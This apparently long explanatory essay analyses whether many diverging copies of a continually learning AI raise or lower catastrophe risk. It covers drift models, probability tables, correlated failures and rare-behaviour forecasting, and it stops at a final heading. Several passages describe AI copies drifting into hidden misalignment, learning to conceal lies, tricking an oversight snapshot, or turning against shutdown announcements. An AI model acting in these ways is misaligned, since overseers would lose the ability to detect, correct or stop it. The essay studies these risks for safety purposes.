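# Many Diverging Copies of a Learning AI: The Risk That One Turns Dangerous, and Diversity as a Hedge

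## Copies that keep learning, and two arguments about them

Most AI systems today learn during a training phase and then stop. The developer fixes the system's weights, the numbers that make it up, and every user gets the same ones. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), a paper on models that learn while they work on a problem, describes most current systems as static after deployment, even though the world keeps changing. A system with continual learning instead keeps learning for as long as it is in use, much as a person does.

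Software is also easy to copy. A developer with one capable continual learner could run thousands of copies of it, all starting from the same trained state and each then learning from its own work. A copy might pick up new values along with new skills, and when its learning changes its values in ways its makers did not intend, that change is drift. A large population of drifting copies might carry more risk than a single one, because any of them might turn dangerous, or less risk, because they would not all turn dangerous at once. There is a serious argument for each view, and both are easiest to follow for a hypothetical AI designed to learn continually.

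### Brain-like AGI

In the opening post of *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (revised 2024), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for an algorithm that can figure things out and get things done the way human adults and societies can. For example, people worked out how to travel to the moon without any evolved instinct for it. Brain-like AGI would do such things using the same broad learning principles as the human brain, whether its programmers took those principles from neuroscience or discovered them independently. Byrnes does not mean a neuron-by-neuron simulation of somebody's brain, and he expects programmers to leave out whatever they don't need, such as the sense of smell.

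*Two subsystems* (revised 2026), the third post in Byrnes's series, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. In this account, the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the hippocampus and the cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its outputs are random early in life and gradually become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, instead follows rules set in advance by the genome. One of its main tasks is to send the Learning Subsystem reward signals, which make some things attractive and others aversive. Similar learning machinery can therefore produce very different animals. For example, a human brainstem might reward high social status and a squirrel's might reward burying nuts in the fall, though Byrnes admits that this is oversimplified.

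Rewards are different from the goals a learner ends up with. A person may want to get out of debt, for example, but the brainstem has no concept of debt. In Byrnes's account, such goals come from an interplay between fixed drives and the concepts the learner has acquired. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains the mechanism he proposes. Circuits that he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict how the Steering Subsystem is about to react, and in doing so they tie its crude signals to learned ideas such as "colleague" or "friend". If that is right, two copies with identical reward code but different lives would form different concepts, and the same drive could end up attached to different things in each.

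In the artificial version, programmers would write most of the steering code and could reward whatever they liked. Byrnes expects them to include what a general intelligence needs to get started, probably some form of curiosity, plus drives that suit their purposes, such as a drive to invent a better solar cell. The instincts behind human sympathy and guilt would be missing unless somebody figured out exactly how they work and persuaded developers to include them. A brain-like AGI could therefore learn as people do but have very different motives.

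Nobody has yet built such a system. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes guesses that a superintelligent one will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could take more or less time. The neuroscience is also in dispute. Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they think the cortex has innate specialised modules. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but describes its details as far from validated.

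So any evidence about how a brain-like AGI's values would change has to come indirectly from something else, mostly large language models. Byrnes argues that language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating human text, that this gives them some of their good behaviour, and that one cannot extrapolate from them to a system that learns from rewards as a brain does. His warning is aimed at optimists, but it also applies to pessimists, because a language model that starts behaving badly under further training is equally indirect evidence about brain-like AGI.

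### Learning with no finishing date

Byrnes illustrates continual learning with a system that meets two ideas in tension. Demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that a minimum wage should reduce employment, yet many studies find that it does not cause unemployment. A language model that reconciles these ideas during training does so through a change in its weights, but if it reconciles them during use, only its temporary activity changes. In a brain-like AGI, training and use would be the same process, run by the same algorithm, and the better understanding would remain for later use. Byrnes sees this as a reason to expect continual learning in any AGI, since designers would have to solve the central problem only once. He compares a person without continual learning to a patient with complete amnesia for anything new.

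Existing systems are already partway there. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), distinguish three levels:

- In-context learning: the system adapts over the course of one session and loses the adaptation when the session ends. Chatbots do this routinely.
- Storage-based learning: the system writes notes to an external store and reads them in later sessions, while its weights stay fixed. The memory features of commercial chatbots work this way.
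- Parameter-based learning: experience after release alters the system itself, usually its weights. This is still mainly a matter of research.

Brain-like AGI would belong at the third level. Pacchiardi and colleagues also state compactly what all three levels have in common. The system's response to an input x comes from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is its internal state, including earlier inputs, memories and weights. In a frozen system z never changes, so every instance gives the same input the same distribution of responses. In a continual learner z depends on history, so two instances with different histories can respond differently to the same input.

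This upsets the usual way of checking an AI for safety, which is to test it thoroughly before release. The test covers essentially what everyone will use if the system is frozen, but only the starting point if it keeps learning. Ideally a developer would test again after every step of learning, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible where each instance adapts often and to its own user. Alignment methods, which aim to give an AI the goals its makers intend, have a similar problem. According to the 2025 keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many of them assume a single static model and do not suit one that keeps changing.

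### One trained adult, a thousand jobs

Byrnes asks the reader to imagine spending decades raising a child into a skilled adult with advanced training in science and engineering, then using a machine to instantly make 1,000 copies of that adult. Each copy would take a different job and need some training for it, but wouldn't have to repeat the childhood. The economics of brain-like AGI would be similar, because the developer would pay for the long initial training once and spread the cost over every copy. Byrnes expects millions of copies before long.

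Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded the AI company SSI, has described something close to this. Talking to Dwarkesh Patel (2025), he imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old", eager and ignorant, whom its makers would send out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. From that point the copies part ways. The one in the hospital meets patients and the one in the software firm meets bug reports, and what each learns affects what it does next, which affects what it meets next. (Patel raised the possibility of merging what all the instances learn, which might keep them more alike.)

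Byrnes grants that an AGI might today be trying in good faith to act ethically and helpfully, but he knows of no way to be sure that it will still be trying after six months of reading new books and having new ideas. He compares it to a newly sworn-in president who sincerely wants to serve the people and resist corruption, and who wants to stay that way. Giving an honest accountant the passwords to every bank account would help, as would meeting regularly with a level-headed friend, but neither is a guarantee. An obvious remedy for the AI is to keep a snapshot of the early system and let it veto what the later one does. Byrnes thinks this is reasonable but incomplete, because the later system might trick the snapshot, or might have changed for the better, in which case the snapshot would hold it back.

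One reason to expect the copies to change as they learn is that learning gives them new choices. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes uses humans as an example. Our ancestors never had to make choices about ice cream or hormonal birth control, and drives that had served reproduction well enough among the old options no longer reliably did so among the new ones. An AI that kept discovering things would likewise keep creating situations in which nobody had tested its values. Byrnes also presents the opposing argument, that good values may carry over to new situations more easily than abilities do, but he is mostly pessimistic.

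Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (2025), examine a more general idea. Their Alignment Drift Hypothesis is that an aligned AI will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers keep selecting for good behaviour with fixed, imperfect measures. They compare this to a warm pot in a cold room, which is in a special state that random motion undoes. Perhaps alignment is a special state too. But they point out that developers would notice and correct open misalignment, so the drift would have to end in hidden misalignment, which is also a special state. The argument therefore needs another reason for drift to run in one direction, e.g. that far more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment.

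Clymer and colleagues' own evidence is thin and mixed. When they fine-tuned one language model repeatedly, they saw little drift, and in another, misalignment rose and then fell. They also simulated a population of 10,000 agents in which detection removed some of those that became misaligned. Drift slowed over time because the fastest drifters were removed first, but the pace depended heavily on how many slow drifters the population started with. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents and leave it open for more powerful systems.

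### Which differences are dangerous

Copies can differ a great deal without any of them being a threat. After a year in their jobs, they may differ in skill, with one knowing drug interactions and another tax law. They may also differ in taste. One may have become blunt and another courteous, or one may favour cautious solutions and another elegant ones. Differences of taste affect how the copies work, but they would all still stop if the people in charge asked them to. A difference in final goals, meaning what a copy pursues for its own sake, could be more dangerous. For example, a copy might come to value its client's profits for their own sake and no longer care about human welfare.

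A dangerous copy is one whose values would lead it to cause catastrophic harm if it had the chance. Byrnes fears an AGI that is callously indifferent to whether its programmers, or anyone else, live or die; it need not hate them. Indifference becomes a threat when the AGI also has strong preferences about how the world should be weeks, months or years from now. Having more resources and avoiding being switched off usually help it bring about the future it prefers, whatever that is, a pattern called instrumental convergence. Byrnes does not think every motive leads to this behavior, and he says that "radically nonhuman" is not a synonym for "dangerous". Even final goals can vary harmlessly, as they do among decent people.

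A dangerous copy's skills still affect how much damage it could do. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a coding system that becomes skilled at breaking into computers as a side effect of helping a security researcher with legitimate work. This skill would make a later change in the system's values worse, even though gaining it doesn't involve a change in values.

### The two arguments

Write N for the number of copies and p for the chance that a given copy becomes dangerous within some stated period. The weakest-link argument runs:

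1. Each copy may drift into danger, so p is greater than zero.
2. The drifts are independent: one copy's turning dangerous makes it neither more nor less likely that another will.
3. One dangerous copy is enough for catastrophe.

Therefore the risk of catastrophe grows with N. Given the first two premises, the chance that at least one copy is dangerous approaches 100% as N increases, however small p is.

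Others have expressed this intuition more loosely. *Unaligned stable loops emerge at scale* points out that very rare behaviour may turn up thousands of times when something happens a trillion times, and raises the concern that such behaviour could then propagate itself. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes the alignment researcher Owain Evans on how a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behaviour in a chatbot with a billion monthly users would affect a lot of people. Evans is describing harm that adds up over many users, whereas the third premise is the much stronger claim that a single copy could do irreparable damage to everyone.

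The diversity argument starts from the opposite worry, that all the copies might be the same:

1. Uniform copies share their flaws, so whatever makes one of them dangerous is likely to make all of them dangerous.
2. Copies with varied values do not all fail together.
3. The sound copies can check the unsound ones.
4. They will in fact do so.

Therefore varied values among the copies lower the risk of catastrophe.

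Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* illustrates the first premise. When several AI agents confirm one another's conclusions, people tend to trust the result, but the agents may in effect be one agent under different labels, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence than it seems. AI companies now write a document, sometimes called a constitution, that sets out the values they want their models to have. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* proposes that each leading company write many of these and build many kinds of AI from them, partly because diversification reduces risk. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* reports a similar proposal by Hector Zenil and colleagues, who argue that perfectly aligning a general AI is impossible and recommend an ecosystem of systems with different goals, in which none may dominate.

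Those proposals concern variety that developers would choose, but drift would produce variety without anyone choosing it, possibly including values that no company would write into a constitution. *Redundant AI alignment*, a blog post, is closer to the case of copies. It uses a mathematical model to examine whether many copies of one roughly aligned AGI could keep each other in check. The model suggests that they probably could at first, that the benefit would probably shrink with time, and that the arrangement would do harm under some assumptions.

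The two arguments are closer than their conclusions suggest. If copies drift independently, each with a modest chance of going wrong, then a large number of them will almost never all go wrong together. The disagreement is about whether, once one copy has turned dangerous and most of the others have not, the others can and will stop it or it is already too late.

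## How the chance of at least one dangerous copy grows with numbers

The first two premises of the weakest-link argument are enough to work out how fast the risk grows. If a given copy becomes dangerous with probability p, it stays safe with probability 1 − p. If the copies drift independently, the chance that all N stay safe is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, so:

chance of at least one dangerous copy = 1 − (1 − p)^N

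For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so the chance of at least one dangerous copy is about 1 − e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. This chance depends only on the product Np, which is also the average number of dangerous copies. If there are ten times as many copies and each is a tenth as likely to become dangerous, the chance stays about the same.

Suppose p is 0.1%, which would make a single copy look fairly safe. Among 1,000 copies, the chance of at least one dangerous copy is 63%, and among 10,000 it is over 99.99%. The same calculation for other values gives:

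| Chance per copy (p) | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

A developer who wants to keep the total under 1% with 1,000 copies therefore needs p to be about 1 in 100,000. With a million copies, which is fewer than Byrnes expects, p would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

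Np is the average number of dangerous copies, which is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and approximates the result as 1. That is the average number of harmful answers per day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 63%, because some days have several. Likewise, when Np is 1, the chance that a population contains no dangerous copy is about 37%, the chance of exactly one is also about 37%, and the chance of more than one is about 26%.

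The table also shows when limiting the number of copies would help. If p were 10%, 30 copies would already carry a 96% risk, so it would hardly matter whether the developer ran a thousand or a million. If p were one in a trillion, even a million copies would carry a risk of only about one in a million. A limit makes a real difference only between these extremes, where Np is near 1 or could be brought below it.

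### Risk over time

The risk grows with time because each copy has longer to drift. If each copy has a chance h of turning dangerous in a year, the chance that at least one of N copies does so within T years is about 1 − e^(−hNT). If h is 1 in 10,000, the chance for 1,000 copies is 9.5% over one year and 39% over five.

This version of the formula counts copy-years, so it gives the same answer for 1,000 copies over five years as for 5,000 copies over one. That is only right if each copy's yearly risk stays the same. If that risk started at 1 in 10,000 and doubled every year, perhaps because the copies kept moving further from the situations they were tested in, the five-year risk for 1,000 copies would be about 95%. If it halved every year, the five-year risk would be about 18%. The yearly risk might fall if detection removed the fastest drifters first, as it did in the simulation by Clymer,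 Westover and Khandelwal.

If the risk rises with length of service, a few old copies are more likely to include a dangerous one than many young copies doing the same amount of work. Suppose a copy's yearly rate of turning dangerous starts at zero and rises steadily by 1 in 10,000 with each year of experience. Then the chance that at least one copy turns dangerous is 71% for 1,000 copies serving five years, and 22% for 5,000 copies serving one year. A developer could therefore lower the risk by replacing each copy after a year with a fresh one in the original state, but this would discard what the old copy had learned and so defeat the purpose of continual learning.

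### How little a clean record can rule out

Nobody knows p for a brain-like AGI, so a developer would have to estimate it from experience. Suppose 1,000 copies run for a year and none turns dangerous. This is encouraging, but it would also be likely if p were 1 in 10,000, and not very surprising if p were 1 in 1,000. One can set an upper limit on p at the value that gives such a year only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^1,000 = 0.05 puts that limit at about 0.3%.

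Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After n trials with no bad event, the 95% upper bound on the event's probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that surgeons remember the rule whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A bound of 0.3% still allows about 30 dangerous copies if the developer then runs 10,000 copies for a year.

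By the same rule, a developer would need about 300 clean copy-years of testing for every copy it plans to run to be 95% confident that the coming year's risk is under 1%. For 1,000 copies, that means 300,000 copy-years, which is 300 times what the deployment itself would run in that year.

The bound is a worst case, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative may lead to errors in further calculations, and recommends stating openly what one believed beforehand. Someone who initially considered every value of p equally likely should expect about 10 dangerous copies among the 10,000 after the clean year. Someone who started with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice that gives more weight to values near zero and one, should expect about 5. Good reasons to think p is tiny, independent of the clean year, would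 lower the figure much further.

Even the 0.3% bound assumes independence and a steady rate. If the copies tend to go wrong together, a thousand clean records are weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. If the rate rises with experience, a clean first year is little evidence that the third will be clean. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a report on how developers could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, calls AIs "drifters" if their preferences change too subtly to notice in a short evaluation. It suggests lengthening the running time gradually, so that developers can see a rising rate of misbehaviour before it becomes dangerous. This works only for misbehaviour that people can see, and a copy that had turned dangerous but was waiting for an opportunity would also have a clean record.

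### Weakest links and best shots

The name "weakest-link argument" echoes a distinction from economics. A public good benefits everyone in a group whether or not they contributed to it, and economists had usually assumed that the total amount was the sum of the contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when a community needs a single breakthrough that anyone might achieve. If three copies scored 9, 9 and 1 on some scale of safety, the group's score would be 19 under summation, 1 under weakest-link and 9 under best-shot.

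If one dangerous copy is enough for catastrophe, safety is a weakest-link good, and the 999 safe copies cannot make up for the dangerous one. In Owain Evans's chatbot example, the harm is closer to a sum, since halving the rate would halve the damage. If any one safe copy could reliably stop any dangerous one, safety would be a best-shot good, and extra copies would make everyone safer. Developers can affect which rule applies. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues give the example of a brake cable that snaps too rarely to show up in testing but will snap in some car once enough are sold. Carmakers cannot rule this out, so they might fit each wheel with its own brake so that the driver can still stop if one fails.

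Hirshleifer was mainly interested in how much people contribute voluntarily. He showed that contributions fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and by more under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed these predictions in the laboratory. People whose own link might break the chain have a good reason to look after it, whereas people who expect somebody else to make the largest contribution can contribute less themselves. The weakest-link result offers no reassurance about dangerous copies, because they don't want the chain to hold. The best-shot problem might apply to sound copies, if each left the job of watching the others to someone else.

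### Good values and bad judgement

A large population can also cause harm even when nobody's values have changed. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone and any member can take some irreversible step alone. Each member judges independently whether the step is worthwhile. If it is harmful, the most optimistic member may still overestimate its value enough to take it, and that member is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released rabbits into the wild. In 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did so, thinking that a few could do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

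In their model, the step has a true value V. Each agent's estimate equals V plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose V is −1, so acting is a mistake, and the errors follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 1. An agent then acts only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If p is now the chance of this mistake, the chance that at least one of N agents acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 58% for five agents and 97% for twenty. With enough copies, a mistake is likely even when the step is much worse. If V is −3, an agent mistakenly acts only about once in 740 times, yet among 1,000 copies at least one would do so 74% of the time.

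This makes copies that have learned different things about the world a concern even if all of them remain kind. But the problem is easier to fix than a change in values, because well-meaning agents have a reason to cooperate. They can share their evidence, or each can become more cautious by asking how good the step would look if all the others had judged it worse. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, where good and bad steps are equally common, two agents do best if they act only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. Copies with a common developer could all adopt such a rule from the start. Giving every copy a veto would go too far, because the most pessimistic copy could then block good steps.

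Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society often manages the problem without anyone reasoning about it. For example, a researcher can forward a doubtful drug candidate because many later stages exist to catch side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and says that future AI is all three. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more strongly, pointing out that Bostrom and his co-authors admit that history does not clearly favour conformity. That seems a fair objection to a general rule against acting alone, but it is weaker when an action could do irreparable damage, because the gains from many good unilateral decisions then cannot make up for the one bad one.

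### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three uses only the fact that no test failed. A developer can learn more by also measuring how close each test came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for language models, which give varying answers to the same query. For each test query, they estimate an elicitation probability, r, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. A query with an r of 1% will usually get a harmless answer if tried once.

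To extrapolate, they first convert each r into a score, −log(−log r), which is higher for riskier queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, suggests that near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score often falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it, for example to find the r that only one query in 100,000 would exceed. To calculate the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, they use 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ), the formula for N copies with different probabilities.

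Jones and colleagues mostly tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, and the overall risk for up to 500,000. The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is still much more informative than knowing only that no failures have occurred so far.

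Another of their experiments is closer to a population of copies. They gave one Claude model 100,000 different sets of instructions, which assigned it various personalities and jobs in fields such as sales or medicine, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. However, copies given different roles in a prompt differ much less than copies that have learned separately for years, and a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it would do.

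Later work has improved the measurements used in such forecasts. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because repeated sampling took too much computation. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then correct mathematically for how much more likely it is than the original to give each answer. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also show that a single try can be misleading. The small model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely response, but to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Harmless-looking rewording sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another estimator that could be used in the same forecasts.

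*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviours without access to the model's internals. The method finds, for example, the worst tenth of responses, then searches similar prompts for the worst tenth of those, and multiplies the fractions, so three such steps reach an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000. It worked with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The behaviours were mild, such as extremely long answers, and the prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often something would happen in real use.

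The best evidence on real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' past conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. They also note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The at-least-one formula gives it about a 10% chance.

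All of this concerns frozen models, which testers can query a million times from the same starting point. For a copy that keeps learning, each sample would have to be a whole working life, which takes much more time and computation. A developer could still borrow the approach of Jones and colleagues by measuring how far each of 1,000 copies has drifted, looking at the ten that have drifted furthest, and extrapolating to 100,000. This would require a measure of drift that a dangerous copy could not fake, and future copies whose experiences were broadly like those of the first thousand. Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only under changes in the number of queries, not the kind.

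### What the formula assumes

Giving every copy the same p is a simplification, but it introduces little error. If the copies are independent but some are riskier than others, using the average p slightly understates the chance that at least one is dangerous. For example, 1,000 copies at 0.1% each give a 63% chance, while one copy at 50% and 999 at 0.05% have about the same average but give a 70% chance.

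The independence assumption matters far more, because copies with the same origin may well turn dangerous together. The formula also assumes that p doesn't depend on N or on what happens to the other copies. A developer with a million copies might supervise each one less closely than a developer with ten, which would raise p as N grew. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) adds that an AI able to replicate itself could spread a single failure to many other systems. In the other direction, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call 1 − (1 − p)^n a naive model of the risk from separate systems, partly because developers who catch one failed attempt would tighten their controls before the next.

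The formula gives the chance that at least one dangerous copy exists. This equals the chance of catastrophe only if a single dangerous copy is certain to cause one. With 1,000 copies and p = 0.1%, the chance that a dangerous copy exists is 63%, but if each dangerous copy acted alone and had a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of such harm would be only about 1%.

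## What changes when copies fail together

The formula for the chance of at least one dangerous copy treats the copies as independent. Suppose instead that either all of them turn dangerous or none do, perhaps because they all started with the same hidden flaw. With 1,000 copies and a 1% chance that any given copy turns dangerous, the average number of dangerous copies is 10 in both cases. If the copies are independent, the actual number will be between 3 and 18 about 99% of the time. If they fail together, it will be zero 99% of the time and 1,000 the other 1%.

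So correlation doesn't change the expected number of dangerous copies, only how they bunch. At a correlation of 0, learning about one copy reveals nothing about another, and at 1 any two copies always turn out the same. In between, at 0.1, discovering that one copy is dangerous would raise the chance for any other from 1% to 10.9%. For 1,000 copies with a 1% chance each:

| Correlation between copies | Chance of any dangerous copy | Average number when there are any | Chance of 100 or more | Chance of a majority |
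|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | over 99.99% | 10 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.01 | 91% | 11 | 0.005% | practically none |
| 0.1 | 35% | 29 | 2.6% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 139 | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 1 (all or none) | 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 1% |

In every row, multiplying the chance that at least one copy is dangerous by the average number of dangerous copies when that happens gives 10. Someone who fears even one dangerous copy should prefer the bottom row, and someone who fears a dangerous majority should prefer the top row. The choice is harder for someone who worries about a sizeable minority, because a group of 100 or more dangerous copies is more likely at a correlation of 0.1 than at either extreme.

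### One draw for the whole population

The three middle rows come from the beta-binomial model. The model first draws a single probability of turning dangerous at random for the whole population. Each copy then independently turns dangerous with that probability. The copies don't influence each other, but their outcomes are correlated because they all depend on the same first draw.

The first draw comes from a beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The average probability is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so an average of 1% and a correlation of 0.1 require α = 0.09 and β = 8.91. Most populations would then be very safe and a few very unsafe, since half of the draws are below about 1 in 30,000 and 2.6% are above 1 in 10.

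We can also calculate the risk one copy at a time. The first copy is safe with probability 8.91/9, or 99%. If it is safe, that is slight evidence that the copies' shared risk is low, so the probability that the second is safe rises to 9.91/10, or 99.1%. After 999 safe copies, the last is safe with probability over 99.99%. Multiplying all 1,000 probabilities gives a 65% chance that every copy is safe, and so a 35% chance that at least one is not, as in the table.

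The draw can also represent a developer's uncertainty about p. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a design is sound, so that no copy will turn dangerous, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that gives each copy a 10% chance of turning dangerous. The average is again 1%. Even if the copies drift independently once the design exists, the developer should treat their failures as correlated, because finding one dangerous copy would reveal the flaw and raise the estimate for every other copy to 10%.

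The same applies to the estimate of about 10 dangerous copies among 10,000 after a clean year, which assumed at the start that every value of p was equally likely. If p were known to be 0.1%, the chance of at least one dangerous copy would be over 99.99%, but because p is uncertain, the chance is about 91%.

Adding more copies does not average out a risk they share. With independent copies, the share that is dangerous typically differs from the expected 1% by about 0.3 percentage points among 1,000 copies and by 0.01 points among a million. With a correlation of 0.1 between copies, it differs by about 3 points at either size. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) prove a similar result for financial firms whose AI agents all use one underlying model. The average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a fixed level, however many agents there are. Their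 numbers are only illustrative. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which tests language models as traders, also predicts that correlated risk will persist as the population grows.

### What the copies have in common

Copies of one brain-like AGI would share several things that could make them fail together:

- **Starting state.** If the original was already dangerous and nobody noticed, every copy is dangerous on its first day.
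- **Reward code.** Any loophole in it is open to all of them.
- **Updates.** A developer might send every copy the same new skill, or a faulty change to the reward code. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, a bad update is a shock to the whole fleet.
- **World events.** Copies in different jobs still live through the same wars, elections and scientific discoveries.

The copies would not share their daily experience, users or tasks. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research on the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems with common parts tend to have common failures, such as wrongly rejecting the same people. It also describes model multiplicity, which suggests that failures could differ, because many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about particular cases. Copies could therefore do equally well in a developer's tests and still differ on cases the tests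 did not cover.

In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), Byrnes expects an AGI's final values to depend in a messy way on its reward function, its environment and random details of how it thinks about things. All copies share the reward function, but they share only part of their environment and few of the random details. His example is a reward function that penalises lying, which is hard to tell apart from one that penalises getting caught lying because both fit the same history of rewards. Every copy would face this ambiguity, but a copy whose users checked its work carefully might learn honesty, while one whose users rarely checked might learn to hide its lies.

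Copies can also share a weakness that is triggered in only some of them. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it that everything has a mind. As it adjusts its values to fit this belief, it stops valuing human lives above those of ants. If the weakness is in the starting state, all the copies have it, but only those that read the book are affected. An obscure book might affect one copy in 10,000, and a bestseller might affect nearly all of them. The correlation between failures depends on how widely the trigger spreads as well as on how similar the copies are.

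The copies might also spread problems to each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between agents that fail on the same inputs because they share a base model and agents that conform to each other as they interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's mistake can become another's input, and how sharing a model makes this worse because the second agent is less likely to notice the error. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, agents that defer to each other more under stress can become correlated even without a common shock. Copies with very different experiences could therefore still fail together if they trusted each other too much.

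### A news event that tips many copies at once

If the developer announced plans to switch off every copy next month, or a leak showed that the developer had been deceiving them for years, the copies would all learn of it within hours. If their shared starting state included a disposition to react badly to such news, a large part of the population could turn dangerous on the same day. This could happen even if no copy had been plotting beforehand and each had sincerely said the day before that it would never resist its developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that similar agents can respond in step to common information.

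The news could also come from one of the copies. A copy that thought about its values for much longer than any test had lasted might conclude that obedience was a mistake and send its reasoning to the others. The more that reasoning relied on experiences the others had not had, the less likely it would be to persuade them.

A clean record is weak evidence about the risk of such events. If 1,000 copies behave well for a year, the developer has 1,000 trials of individual drift but only one trial of how the copies respond to a year's news. If the chance of an event that turns most of the copies dangerous is the same each year, then after five clean years the 95% upper limit on that chance would still be 45% a year, however many copies had been running. Testers can show the copies invented news stories, but they would have to think of the right one and make it convincing.

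Shared shocks do not remove the risk from individual drift. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 0.1% chance of turning dangerous through its own experience, and there is also a 1% chance of an event that makes 90% of them dangerous. The average number of dangerous copies is again about 10. There is a 64% chance of at least one dangerous copy, nearly all of it from individual drift. The event accounts for the 1% chance that a majority become dangerous. The correlation between copies is about 0.8, which by the table should make even one dangerous copy quite unlikely. A single correlation figure can therefore mislead. Assessing a real population would require knowing which causes are shared and how many copies each could make dangerous.

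### Would the copies stay alike?

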